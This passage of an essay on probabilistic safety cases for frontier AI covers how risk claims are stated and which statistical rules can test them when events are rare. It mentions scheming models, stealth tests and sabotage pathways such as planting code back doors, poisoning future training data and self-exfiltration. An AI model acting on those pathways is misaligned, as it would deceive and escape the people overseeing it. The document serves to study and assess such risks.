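# Testing probabilistic safety cases for advanced AI when the events are rare

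## What a probabilistic safety case claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The system's developer or operator writes it, and someone else, usually a regulator or outside reviewer, judges it. The practice formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries including car making, healthcare and high-rise building have since taken it up. Since 2024 it has also become a common proposal for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme that year, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies.

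A safety case is probabilistic when its conclusion states the risk as a number. Much of the AI work builds on *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which calls for an estimate that the probability of the AI systems causing a catastrophe during a "deployment window" is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. The deployment window is the period an approval lasts before regulators must review it. A catastrophe is devastation on a stated scale, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and the AI systems count as its cause if it would have been unlikely without their direct involvement. Clymer and colleagues want lower thresholds for worse outcomes. A developer may argue that the systems are incapable of the harm, that controls around them would stop it, that they would reliably not attempt it or, for much more capable systems, that trustworthy AI advisers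 vouch for them.

Feakins and colleagues object that this framing starts too late, at the decision to deploy. Aircraft engineers justify an engine by the decisions they made throughout its design, and successful tests are only one part of that justification. An AI developer who looks only at the deployment decision ends up arguing that a system is safe because nobody has found it doing harm. That argument is weak when the harm is rare, because people usually wouldn't have observed any harm from a dangerous system either.

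The conclusion that a safety case argues for is its top-level claim, and the argument proceeds by breaking that claim into smaller ones. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a case for a fictional robot maker, RobotCorp, that wants Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots working alongside people. The probability of unacceptable harm over three months divides like this:

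- Harm from any cause: below 1 in 10,000
  - Harm involving human malice: below 1 in 20,000
  - Harm without human malice: below 1 in 20,000
    - From mistakes: below 1 in 40,000
    - From scheming, in which the AI covertly pursues aims the company never gave it: below 1 in 40,000

These figures are a risk budget, and nobody has measured them. The draft lists the missing derivation of the 1 in 10,000 among its open doubts. It also requires each possible harm to fall on exactly one branch, so that the shares add up, but acknowledges that this rule has not been tried on harms with mixed causes. Overlap between branches doesn't invalidate an upper limit, because counting a harm twice only overstates the risk. Leaving a harm out of every branch can understate it. This could happen if a careless employee and a scheming agent each contributed half of the cause and each team assumed that the other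 had covered it. The draft also splits the scheming branch into harm through product code and harm through the agent's direct actions on company systems, but mistakenly allocates the whole 1 in 40,000 to product code, leaving nothing for direct actions.

### Chance, credence and confidence

Probability has two meanings that are easily confused. A chance is a feature of the world, such as the rate at which a valve sticks or a model gives out a dangerous recipe, and it doesn't depend on who studies it. A credence is a person's degree of belief, so two engineers with different evidence can hold different credences about the same valve without either being mistaken. Clymer and colleagues' definition involves both, perhaps unavoidably, because the catastrophe has some chance of happening and an estimate of that chance reflects the beliefs of whoever made it.

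A probability can also be part of a claim or express confidence in the claim. "The rate is below one in a million" is a claim about a probability, and "We are 95% sure that the rate is below one in a million" adds a level of confidence in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains this confidence using the example of a weather forecaster. If past forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can attach 95% confidence to the next one, based on how reliable those forecasts have been. The forecaster has a long record of forecasts and outcomes, but no comparable record exists for AI safety cases, so the confidence figure has to come from a judgement about the argument.

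The same paper describes a choice that developers face. They can make a very strong claim, such as "the deployed system does not pose any cyber risk", and accept low confidence in it, or they can claim only that the probability of harm above a certain size is no more than some percentage, and hope for higher confidence. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief in the system's safety as a function of both numbers and leave the function open. The ordinary rule for averaging over cases supplies one. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, and thinks that if this is wrong the chance is about 1 in 100. Her credence in a catastrophe that year is then at most

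0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006,

or six in 10,000. Most of that comes from the 5% of doubt. If the developer tightened the claim a hundredfold, to 1 in a million, with no change in the assessor's confidence, the total would only fall to five in 10,000. A very small number inside a claim is therefore worth little without high confidence in the argument, which Barrett and colleagues found hard to reach even for a small fragment of a case.

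### Rare events and single events

How far observation can help depends heavily on what the claim is about. Compare:

- Claim A: fewer than one ordinary conversation in a million with the model yields seriously dangerous help.
- Claim B: the chance that the deployed model causes a catastrophe within a year is below 1 in 10,000.
- Claim C: the chance that AI causes human extinction this century is 10%.

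The event in Claim A is rare but repeatable. There are millions of conversations, and counting can continue after a bad answer, so it is natural to interpret the number as a chance. Extinction can happen only once, and there is only one century to observe. Either outcome is compatible with a 10% probability, and if extinction occurs, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Most people who give such a figure are reporting a credence, whatever they think about chances.

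Claim B is harder to classify. It concerns a single trial, because a particular model has only one first year, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence for the claim. Even if the true chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit, there would be a 99% chance of seeing none that year. But an assessor who considers other models and other years similar enough can pool their results.

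Even Claim A cannot strictly contradict a finite set of observations, because a rate of one in a million allows any sequence of outcomes. An assessor therefore needs a linking rule, which comes from outside the probability calculus and specifies which observations count against a probability and how strongly.

### Stating the claim so that an observation could bear on it

Such a rule helps only if the assessor knows what the safety case claims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers had trouble establishing this for a safety case that Google DeepMind had published, which argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers could find no definition of severe harm. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language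 model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. DeepMind also did not justify how long the case would stay valid. Before they could continue, the reviewers had to set their own threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

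The threshold for severe harm determines whether there are past events to learn from. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, on an estimate the reviewers cite, cost $2 billion or more in the UK alone. This was a severe harm by the reviewers' threshold, although no AI schemed, and it came from one bad change that passed through ordinary controls. RobotCorp sets a far lower threshold of a $10 million loss, a single death or more than one casualty. A company could expect to learn something about events of that size from its own industry's accident records, but no such records exist for extinction.

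The period needs the same care. RobotCorp's claim covers three months, but it includes harm over the whole lifetime of the products built with the agent. Code that the agent writes in the last week could injure someone years later, so nobody could know the total harm when the three months end.

A probabilistic safety claim also specifies its conditions of use. RobotCorp's claim covers only a particular combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions, and an updated agent may not merge code until it passes validation again. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, up to April 2026. At the limit set by Claim A, 133 million conversations would contain about 133 with seriously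 dangerous help. But a count from the contractors' conversations would describe the model without its filters, so it could neither support nor undermine a claim about the public using the model with the filters on.

Finally, someone has to be able to notice a failure. A user who wanted dangerous help and got it will not complain, so Claim A needs people or software to grade a sample of conversations. Their errors affect the result. If the graders catch half of the dangerous answers, the observed rate is half the true one. The table gives one illustrative way to fill in the claims, and a developer might well choose other details.

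| | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | An answer that specialists would judge a real step towards a mass-casualty weapon | One incident with over 1,000 deaths that would have been unlikely without the model | No humans left alive, with AI as the main cause |
| Exposure | Conversations with the general public | All copies of one model, taken together | Humanity, once |
| Period | Six months from release | Twelve months of use, counting harm that surfaces up to three years later | Until the end of 2100 |
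| Conditions | Named version, filters on | Named version, tools and permissions; theft of the model included | Whatever the world does, including attempts at prevention |
| Who would notice | Graders reading a random sample | Outside investigators with access to the logs | Nobody |

The choice of exposure can change the number more than anything the model does. Every frequency depends on a reference class, the set of cases in which the event is counted, so the same logs can give different frequencies. Suppose graders find five dangerous answers in 10 million conversations, all of them among the 2,500 conversations in which the user was deliberately seeking such help. The rate is 1 in 2 million over all conversations, which is well within Claim A, but 1 in 500 among the conversations in which users sought that help. If people then start using the model twice as much for homework and cooking,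 the first rate falls without making anyone safer. The meaning of "ordinary" in Claim A therefore matters a great deal, because if it excludes conversations with would-be attackers, the claim leaves out the users who worry the assessor most.

### Ratings in words

Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions on their own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report on Claude Opus 4.6 also called the risk "very low but not negligible". It covered only harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excluded cases in which people who intend harm play a central role.

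An assessor could restate that second rating as a numerical claim. For example, the chance is below 1 in 10,000 that, in the twelve months after release, Claude Opus 4.6 takes an action that contributes significantly to an incident with more than 1,000 deaths. The claim assumes that the release-day monitoring and permissions stay in place, and it covers only cases where no user intends harm. Outside investigators with access to the logs would judge whether the contribution was significant. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented for this example. Another reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and the wording doesn't rule out either.

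"Significant contribution" is still awkward to check, because the contribution might come years before the deaths. Anthropic's later risk report for August 2026 offers a way around this by listing pathways through which a model could do this kind of damage. They include planting back doors in code, poisoning the training data of future models and copying itself out of the company's control. Somebody could catch each of these events within the year, so a claim about any of them would be easier to check than a claim about the eventual catastrophe.

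The reference class matters here too. If the limit for one model over one year is 1 in 10,000, the yearly limit is about 1 in 2,000 for a developer that runs five such models, and about 1 in 400 for an industry of five such developers. All 25 models could accurately be rated "very low", but a government concerned with the total might use a different phrase.

Verbal ratings also blur the difference between the probability of harm and the assessor's confidence in that estimate. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, explains that Anthropic splits the risk from misalignment into three factors: the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that no safeguard prevents. Anthropic then argues about each factor in words. The factors supported a rating of "very low", but Anthropic settled on "low" because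 its uncertainty had increased. That may well be prudent, but a reader who sees only the final rating cannot tell whether the model has become more dangerous or the assessor less certain. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) attributed the same change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The scale also doesn't register every change in risk. In another report, Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" while adding that the risk was higher than before.

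An outside reviewer can still find that the evidence for a verbal rating is inadequate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk of a catastrophe through AI that automates research. METR was judging the argument for the rating. To find that events had contradicted the rating, it would have needed a statement of which events count against it.

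*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues bluntly against leaving out the numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay in a series that presents its authors' own views. They read the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept or included a process for producing probabilities. The companies wrote as though their tests revealed what a model could do, although a test gives only a lower bound, and they listed the dangers they could foresee instead of estimating the total risk. In several quotations, Collman, Rogero and Brewer insert the words they think are missing, so that safeguards match the risks "{we assess to be} posed". In effect, the insertions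 turn statements about chances back into credences. They want a published estimate of the total risk, including a figure for dangers that nobody has thought of, and they would accept a guess, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

Their best point is that many small risks could add up to a large one. Anthropic's framework promised a compelling case that no single threat the company had left unevaluated carried substantial risk, but finding out whether those threats are substantial together requires numbers that can be summed. Anthropic's later reports do give an overall rating, which meets part of the complaint, but the rating is in words, which can't be summed.

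Some researchers defend qualitative ratings. Feakins and colleagues regard qualitative argument as accepted practice in both traditional safety engineering and AI, and expect many of the older quantitative methods to work poorly on systems as unpredictable as frontier models. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case considered likelihood ratios, which express how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. They kept these figures out of their main text because the inputs would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was whether DeepMind's tests measured the right thing. Instead, they used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The grades showed a difference that a single number would probably have hidden. DeepMind's stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model was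 not reliably stealthy on those tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth to do harm in deployment.

RobotCorp's budget is a similar warning. It starts from an unexplained 1 in 10,000 and halves it repeatedly, so the resulting figures look calculated but have no basis. Collman and colleagues are right that other people can correct a stated number, but only if the event it refers to is clear. An assessor can do more with "very low" for an event the developer has specified, along with the period and the people who would notice, than with "below 1 in 10,000" for an undefined severe harm.

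## Rules that say which observations count against a probability

### Why no record contradicts a probability

Take Claim A at its limit, where exactly one ordinary conversation in a million yields seriously dangerous help. Assume that conversations are independent, so that one dangerous answer makes the next neither more nor less likely. A log of n conversations with k dangerous answers, in a particular order, then has the probability

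p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), with p = 0.000001.

Suppose a safety case claims that a model gives dangerous help in one in a million conversations, independently of one another. Every possible number of failures in a log then has a probability above zero. Even a log in which all 100,000 conversations gave dangerous help would have a probability of 1 in 10^600,000, so the claim doesn't rule it out. The same is true of any claimed rate strictly between 0 and 1, whereas a single failure contradicts a claim that the model never fails.

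This result was a problem for the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) discusses a coin that lands the same way every time. Anybody would soon stop believing that the coin was fair, but no finite run of tosses contradicts its fairness, and a fair coin tossed for long enough should produce a run that long. Repeating the improbable result doesn't create a contradiction either, because ten bad calendar quarters in a row also have a positive probability.

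The law of large numbers can't justify the assumption that very improbable things don't happen, because its conclusion is itself a probability. Jacob Bernoulli proved, in a book published in 1713, that for any margin, however narrow, the probability that the observed frequency lies within that margin of p approaches 1 as the number of trials grows. A large gap between frequency and rate is therefore very improbable in a long series, but predicting that no such gap will occur requires the same assumption. Popper found the same circularity in the physicist's habit of defining a probability as the value that frequencies settle on. Only "almost all" long series settle, and "almost all" here means "very probably". Appealing to how often whole series fail to settle only produces another probability.

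Without some further rule, people can use probability to explain anything. Popper imagined a universe of particles moving at random. If it lasted long enough, the particles would at some point happen to move for a while as the law of gravity requires, and someone could claim that we live in that period. A developer could likewise explain any number of dangerous answers as a run of bad luck.

### Deciding to rule out the improbable

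Popper's remedy was a methodological rule that scientists should never explain "reproducible regularities" as "accumulations of accidents", which in practice means ignoring extremely small probabilities. He anticipated the objection that nobody can say how small is small enough, and replied that in physics the exact cut-off hardly matters. Suppose a box holds 10^20 gas molecules, each equally likely to be in either half. If a physicist ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000, the share in the left half may differ from 50% by up to about 1.6 parts in 10 billion. If she ignores only those below 1 in a trillion, it may differ by up to about 3.6 parts in 10 billion. No ordinary pressure gauge could detect either difference, so she would draw the same conclusion from her measurements with either cut-off.

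That reply fails when the events are rare. In 100,000 conversations, a rate of one in a million gives an average of 0.1 dangerous answers, with these probabilities:

| Dangerous answers | Probability at a rate of one in a million |
|---|---|
| One or more | 9.5% |
| Two or more | 0.47% |
| Three or more | 0.015% |

Popper could leave vague how improbable a result must be to count as ruled out, but here that cut-off determines how many dangerous answers it takes to reject Claim A. With a cut-off of 10%, an assessor would reject the claim after one. With 5% or 1% she would reject it after two, and with 0.1% after three.

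His emphasis on reproducible effects causes a second difficulty. Popper accepted that all the gas in a container might gather for a moment in one corner. But a physicist who saw this could not reproduce it, and so could never establish whether he had made a mistake. Under Popper's rule, therefore, only deviations that people can predict and repeat count against a probability. That is sensible in a laboratory, but it would stop an assessor from counting a single catastrophe against Claim B, and she could not reasonably repeat the catastrophe to check. The rule works only slightly better for Claim A. Engineers can enter the same prompt again and confirm that the model gives dangerous help every time, which shows that the danger is real. But this doesn't show how often users write such prompts, which is the frequency Claim A is about.

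### Which improbable outcomes count

An older rule, Cournot's principle, does apply to single events. The statistician Glenn Shafer states it in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting* (2007) as "an event of small or zero probability singled out in advance will not happen". Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician, wrote in 1843 that a heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip but that this was physically impossible because its probability was vanishingly small. He also argued that probability theory connects to the world only by ruling out such events. Paul Lévy defended that stronger thesis in the 1920s, and in the 1940s Émile Borel called the principle "the only law of chance".

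To apply the rule to Claim A, the assessor announces before grading starts that the improbable event is two or more dangerous answers in the next 100,000 conversations. If it happens, she rejects the claim. She has to name the event beforehand because almost any log contains something improbable. Suppose the only dangerous answer comes in conversation 48,211. The probability of a failure at exactly that point was one in a million, so if she could choose the event afterward, she could count any single failure against the claim.

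But announcing the event in advance doesn't solve the lottery paradox. Every ticket in a large lottery has a tiny probability of winning, so Cournot's principle lets someone predict before the draw that each ticket will lose, and one of those predictions will be wrong. Safety cases can produce the same paradox. If 10,000 independent deployments each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, someone applying the principle to each one would predict that it will pass safely, although the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

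Many philosophers and mathematicians consider the paradox fatal. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, quotes Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms, who call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy" and wonder whether its famous defenders were trying to avoid questions about what probability means. Shafer responds by weakening the principle. He replaces practical certainty with prediction, which a person makes in advance and may get wrong, and he allows predictions only for simple events. In the old French lottery, officials drew five numbers out of 90, and nobody would have had time to make the five billion predictions needed to cover every ordered result. The French government ignored the possibility that a player would guess all five numbers.

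For Shafer, a probability is simple if a simple betting strategy proves it. An event has a probability of 95%, for example, if a betting strategy multiplies the bettor's money by 20 unless the event happens. This makes "simple" less vague, although someone still has to judge which strategies are simple. The definition also gives Diaconis and Skyrms much of what they wanted, since an event of low probability no longer counts as impossible. In *On Testing by Imaginary Betting*, Shafer goes further and permits the prediction only for a forecaster who has withstood similar tests before. This condition is hard to meet for a developer whose safety case concerns a new kind of model, because nobody has had the chance to test comparable forecasts.

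Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science, tried to keep Popper's approach and avoid the lottery problem by restricting which improbable outcomes count against a hypothesis. In *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements*, Gillies (1971) proposed, in substance, that a result falsifies a hypothesis if it falls in a region that is improbable as a whole and in which each value is much less probable than the most probable value overall. All lottery tickets are equally probable, so the winning number cannot falsify the hypothesis that the draw was fair. For Claim A, the most probable number of dangerous answers is zero, at about 90%. Getting exactly two is 200 times less probable, so two would count against the claim. In 1972 Popper added a note to his book crediting Gillies with a new solution.

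The trouble comes from Neyman's paradox, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. When a quantity is continuous, the probability of any single value is zero, so the rule has to compare densities (probability per unit of the scale). Densities change when someone measures the same quantity on a different scale.

Suppose a developer claims that a model gives dangerous answers at random, on average once every 1,000 hours, and the first comes after 10 hours. If the claim is true, the probability of one coming that early is only about 1%. Suppose also that an assessor rejects the claim when the observation is among the 5% of outcomes with the lowest probability density. If she measures the waiting time in hours, the density is highest at zero and falls steadily, so she does not reject the claim at 10 hours. She would reject it only after a wait of about 3,000 hours or longer, when the model seems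 safer than claimed. If she measures failures per hour instead, the same observation becomes 0.1 per hour, a hundred times the claimed rate. The density there is very low, so she rejects the claim. The facts and the hypothesis are the same in both cases, and neither scale is more natural than the other.

De Maré (1972) responded to Gillies's approach in *A Comment on Gillies's Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements*, and Redhead (1974) turned the paradox against it in *On Neyman's Paradox and the Theory of Statistical Tests*. Albert (2002) was still working on a solution in *Resolving Neyman's Paradox*. The version with the hours doesn't affect counts of failures, because relabelling a count doesn't change its probability. But the example still shows that the rule leaves out the alternative hypothesis. We can see that an early failure is the worrying result because we know that the alternative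 to fear is a higher failure rate.

### Two ways to be wrong

Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, argued that a purely probabilistic theory of tests requires alternative hypotheses and the probabilities of two kinds of error. A Type I error is rejecting the tested hypothesis when it is true, and a Type II error is accepting it when it is false. In the tests Neyman developed with Egon Pearson, the statistician chooses in advance which results will lead to rejection. Mayo (1992) describes such a test as a mapping from possible outcomes to hypotheses.

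With these tests an assessor can see the price of each cut-off for Claim A. The table assumes 100,000 independent conversations.

| Reject Claim A at | Wrongly rejects a rate of 1 in a million | Misses a rate of 1 in 100,000 | Misses a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous answer | 9.5% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Two | 0.47% | 74% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.015% | 92% | 0.3% |

A conventional 5% test rejects the claim if two or more events occur. It would almost certainly reject a model a hundred times worse than claimed, but would pass a model ten times worse about three times in four. The 5% limit applies only to the chance of rejecting a model that meets the claim, not to the chance of passing a dangerous one. An assessor who is more worried about dangerous models might prefer to reject after one event and accept that about a tenth of models exactly at the claimed limit will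 fail.

The regulator could also swap the hypotheses, presuming that the model is over the limit and requiring the developer to produce evidence to reject that. No developer could do so with this sample, because a model exactly at the limit gets through 100,000 conversations without a dangerous answer nine times in ten. Even a perfect record would therefore not count as evidence of a lower rate at the 5% level. Swapping the hypotheses changes only who has to prove what, and a regulator should settle that before anyone collects data.

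The usual complaint about Neyman-Pearson tests is that their error rates describe how a rule performs over many uses, while a regulator has one model to judge. George Barnard, a statistician sympathetic to Neyman's rival Ronald Fisher, illustrated this with the 1919 eclipse expeditions, which photographed stars near the sun to test Einstein's theory of gravity. Because of bad weather, the astronomers could not have planned for the number of usable photographs they got. Mayo (2018) recounts in *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference* that Barnard thought it laughable to claim greater precision because a repeat of the expedition might yield more photographs. Similarly, if graders planned to read 100,000 conversations but managed 60,000, the assessor should calculate the error rates for the 60,000. The test that rejects at two events then misses a tenfold excess 88% of the time instead of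 74%. This answers Barnard's example, but some people will still want to know what the record shows about the particular model being assessed.

Statisticians disagree about which observations count against a probability. Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, considers it most troubling that three standard approaches can lead to quite different practical conclusions. Fisher reported a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. Harold Jeffreys calculated the probability of the hypothesis itself, and Neyman fixed the error rates in advance. If there were one dangerous answer in the 100,000 conversations, Neyman's 5% test would accept Claim A. The p-value would be 9.5%, which Fisher's followers might call weak evidence against the claim. Jeffreys would rely mainly on the likelihood ratio. Compared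 with a rate of 1 in a million, one failure is about four times more probable at a rate of 1 in 100,000, but about 200 times less probable at 1 in 10,000. Whether this result supports the developer's claim or counts against it therefore depends on which alternative rate the assessor compares it with.

### Betting against the claim

Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, proposes a rule that makes the choice of alternative explicit and reports evidence by degrees. He treats a probability claim as an offer to sell bets at the odds it implies. The critic picks a payoff S that is never negative, pays its expected value according to the claim, and then sees the outcome y. The betting score is the factor by which she has multiplied her stake:

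betting score = S(y) / E(S), where E(S) is the payoff's expected value under the claim.

If someone betting against a claimed probability multiplies her money by a large factor, she has evidence against the claim. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might deserve attention and that people might consider 100 or 1,000 conclusive. The money can be imaginary, but she must declare the bet before the outcome is known.

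An ordinary significance test is the special case in which the critic makes an all-or-nothing bet. If she bets on an event with a 5% probability, she gets 20 times her stake when it happens and loses the stake otherwise. Shafer uses this to explain what is misleading about p-values. Someone who sees a p-value of 1 in 200 could have multiplied her money by 200 if she had known the result before betting. She didn't know it, so giving her credit for that win would be cheating.

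Every bet also implies an alternative hypothesis, and the score is the likelihood ratio between that alternative and the claim. The table compares two bets against Claim A on 100,000 conversations. A critic who suspected a rate of 1 in 100,000 would choose the graded bet.

| Dangerous answers | Score, all-or-nothing bet on two or more | Score, graded bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.1 |
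| 2 | 214 | 41 |
| 3 | 214 | 407 |

After a single failure, the first critic is bankrupt, while the second has about four times her stake and can keep betting. If the next 100,000 conversations contain two more failures, her score grows by a factor of about 41, from about 4.1 to about 165. Scores can be multiplied even if nobody planned the second sample, which makes betting convenient for tests that run continuously after release.

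The main objection concerns the choice of bet. *There are natural scores* (2021), a published comment on Shafer's paper, argues that researchers need to justify their score in terms of the study's goals, because uncountably many scores are mathematically possible. It also calls for real examples in which the sampling assumptions are uncertain.

The freedom to choose the bet is a serious worry when one side has an interest in the answer. Suppose the developer picks the bet and sets the alternative at 1 in 10,000. About ten failures would then be expected, and a sample with two gives a score of 0.5, which looks like mild support for Claim A. Shafer can reply that the implied alternative is at least visible, so an outsider can object to it. Shafer also describes averaging several strategies. A critic who put half her stake on each alternative would finish with about 21 times her money after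 two failures, and would still do very well if there were ten. I would trust a bet chosen by an outside assessor more than one chosen by the developer, however good the mathematics.

Wrong sampling assumptions can do as much damage, and they affect every rule. If users who get one dangerous answer usually come back for a second, failures arrive in pairs. A model exactly at Claim A's limit would then produce two or more failures in about 5% of samples of 100,000 consecutive conversations, ten times as often as if conversations were independent. Grading errors do more damage. If graders wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 50,000, a model that never gives a dangerous answer will get two or more flags in about 59% of such samples. Specialists would need to confirm each flagged answer before it counted as a failure.

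A low betting score is also weaker evidence for a forecaster's probabilities than it seems, because the forecaster can choose them specifically to defeat the betting strategy. Shafer's paper on defensive forecasting describes how to do this. Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni have shown that strategic experts can pass many tests without knowing anything about the subject.

### When there is only one exposure

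Claim B, with its limit of 1 in 10,000, has a single exposure and therefore only two possible outcomes, so any rule with a cut-off treats very different limits alike. Under a 5% rule, a catastrophe would count against a limit of 1 in 25, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. A developer could replace one of these limits with another without changing the result of the test.

Many exposures would help distinguish a claimed catastrophe probability of 1 in 100,000 per year from one of 1 in a billion. Over 100,000 comparable model-years, the first claim implies about a 63% probability of at least one catastrophe, so a single catastrophe would be unsurprising. The second implies a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a 5% rule would reject that claim if a catastrophe occurred. However, no developer has 100,000 comparable model-years, and few people would want to continue collecting data after a catastrophe.

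Betting scores distinguish the claims after one event, but only by degree. If a catastrophe happens, a critic who staked everything on it multiplies her money by at least 10,000 under Claim B, by 100,000 if the limit was 1 in 100,000, and by a billion if it was 1 in a billion. All three scores are far above the level that Shafer thinks people might find conclusive. They are also the largest possible, because the bet's implied alternative is that a catastrophe is certain, which few critics believe. A critic who thinks the chance is 1 in 100 would put 1% of her stake on a catastrophe and the rest on a year without one. If the catastrophe happens, her score against a chance of 1 in 10,000 is 100.

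If the year is quiet, she loses about 1% of her stake. A catastrophe favours a chance of 1 in 100 over a chance of 1 in 10,000 by a likelihood ratio of 100, while a quiet year favours the lower chance by a ratio of only 1.01. It would therefore take about 463 quiet years to cancel out one catastrophe.

Mayo explains the general principle with the 1919 eclipse. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight passing the edge of the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure. One set of photographs was blurred. If all of them had been, the astronomers would have found no bending, but this would have been poor evidence against Einstein's theory because their crude instruments would probably have missed the effect even if it existed. A quiet year is poor evidence for Claim B for the same reason. But the asymmetry depends on exposure and shrinks as the test gains power. Once astronomers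 had instruments that could reliably detect the bending, failing to find it would have counted against the theory.

The event also has to be checked before it counts against the probability. Mayo separates the question of whether light was deflected from whether the sun's gravity deflected it. Investigators of an AI catastrophe would similarly have to establish that the model caused it under the conditions that the claim specifies. If someone had switched off a safeguard, the catastrophe might refute only the company's assurance that the safeguard would stay on, but a regulator would have reason to withdraw approval whether or not the catastrophe refuted the probability.

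The number of claims under test matters too. Shafer gives the example of a scientist who tests 20 factors at the 5% level and finds one effect. If she bet a dollar on each, she staked 20 dollars and got 20 back, so her overall score is 1. Similarly, if critics bet equal amounts against 10,000 separate deployments, each with a chance of exactly 1 in 10,000, one catastrophe would leave them as a group with only the money they started with. The one winning critic would have an impressive score, but this is the lottery paradox again. There are far fewer than 10,000 frontier models, so a catastrophe from one of them would still be strong evidence against a claimed limit of 1 in 10,000.

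### Is the rule a convention?

Nothing in the probability calculus determines that 5% is the right cut-off or that a score of 100 is enough. Popper openly called his rule a methodological decision. Bruno de Finetti treated all probabilities as credences, and some of his followers deny that anyone needs a rejection rule. But Dawid, in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, takes seriously the criticism that a theory based only on credences needs something further to be more than a branch of psychology.

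Defining probability as a long-run physical disposition would not remove the assessor's need for a rule about which observations count against it, because such a disposition permits any finite record. In *An Objective Theory of Probability*, Gillies used falsifiability to connect probability with experience, instead of defining probability so that experiments test it directly. His later theory treats objective probabilities as propensities, or physical dispositions that show themselves over the long run. *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* (2014) argues that theories of this type also run into a version of Humphreys' paradox. The calculus allows a probability that a filter was off, given that a dangerous answer got through. But the answer had no disposition to switch off the filter beforehand, so this probability can't be a propensity.

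A rule for rejecting probability claims is still a convention even when its error rates have been calculated. "This test wrongly rejects a true claim 0.47% of the time" is itself a probability claim, which no finite series of tests could contradict. Testing it would require another rule with its own error rates, so somebody has to stop the regress by deciding to act.

A rule for rejecting a probability is a convention, but it can have good reasons behind it. Neyman, in *Tests of Statistical Hypotheses and Their Use in Studies of Natural Phenomena*, described tests as a way to reduce the frequency of misdirected activities. On that view, the cut-off should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suspending a safe model costs its developer money and deprives users of a useful product, while keeping a dangerous one in service may lead to deaths. There is no special reason to use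 the 5% cut-off that suits a psychology journal. Once people have agreed on a rule, whether a record breaks it is a matter of fact, even though the rule is a convention.

For Cournot and Lévy, a probability claim had empirical content only through the events it ruled out. If the rule for ruling them out is a convention, the claim's content depends partly on that convention. When a safety case states a limit of 1 in 10,000 without a linking rule, the assessor can't tell what would count against it. With a 5% rule and a single year's exposure, one event would rule out a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it would also rule out a limit of 1 in 25. Any reason to believe the smaller limit must therefore come from evidence other than the year's outcome.

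For Claim A, a Neyman-Pearson test with both error rates reported seems the best of these rules, because the events repeat and the assessor can see which dangerous models she would miss. A graded bet is a useful addition if grading continues. For Claim B, she can do little better than a betting score with a stated alternative and a rule that approval is withdrawn after one confirmed catastrophe. In both cases, the developer and the regulator should write the rule into the safety case before release. Otherwise, if a second dangerous answer appears, the developer will be able to make a good argument for a cut-off of three.

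## How many failure-free trials a direct test needs

### The rule of three

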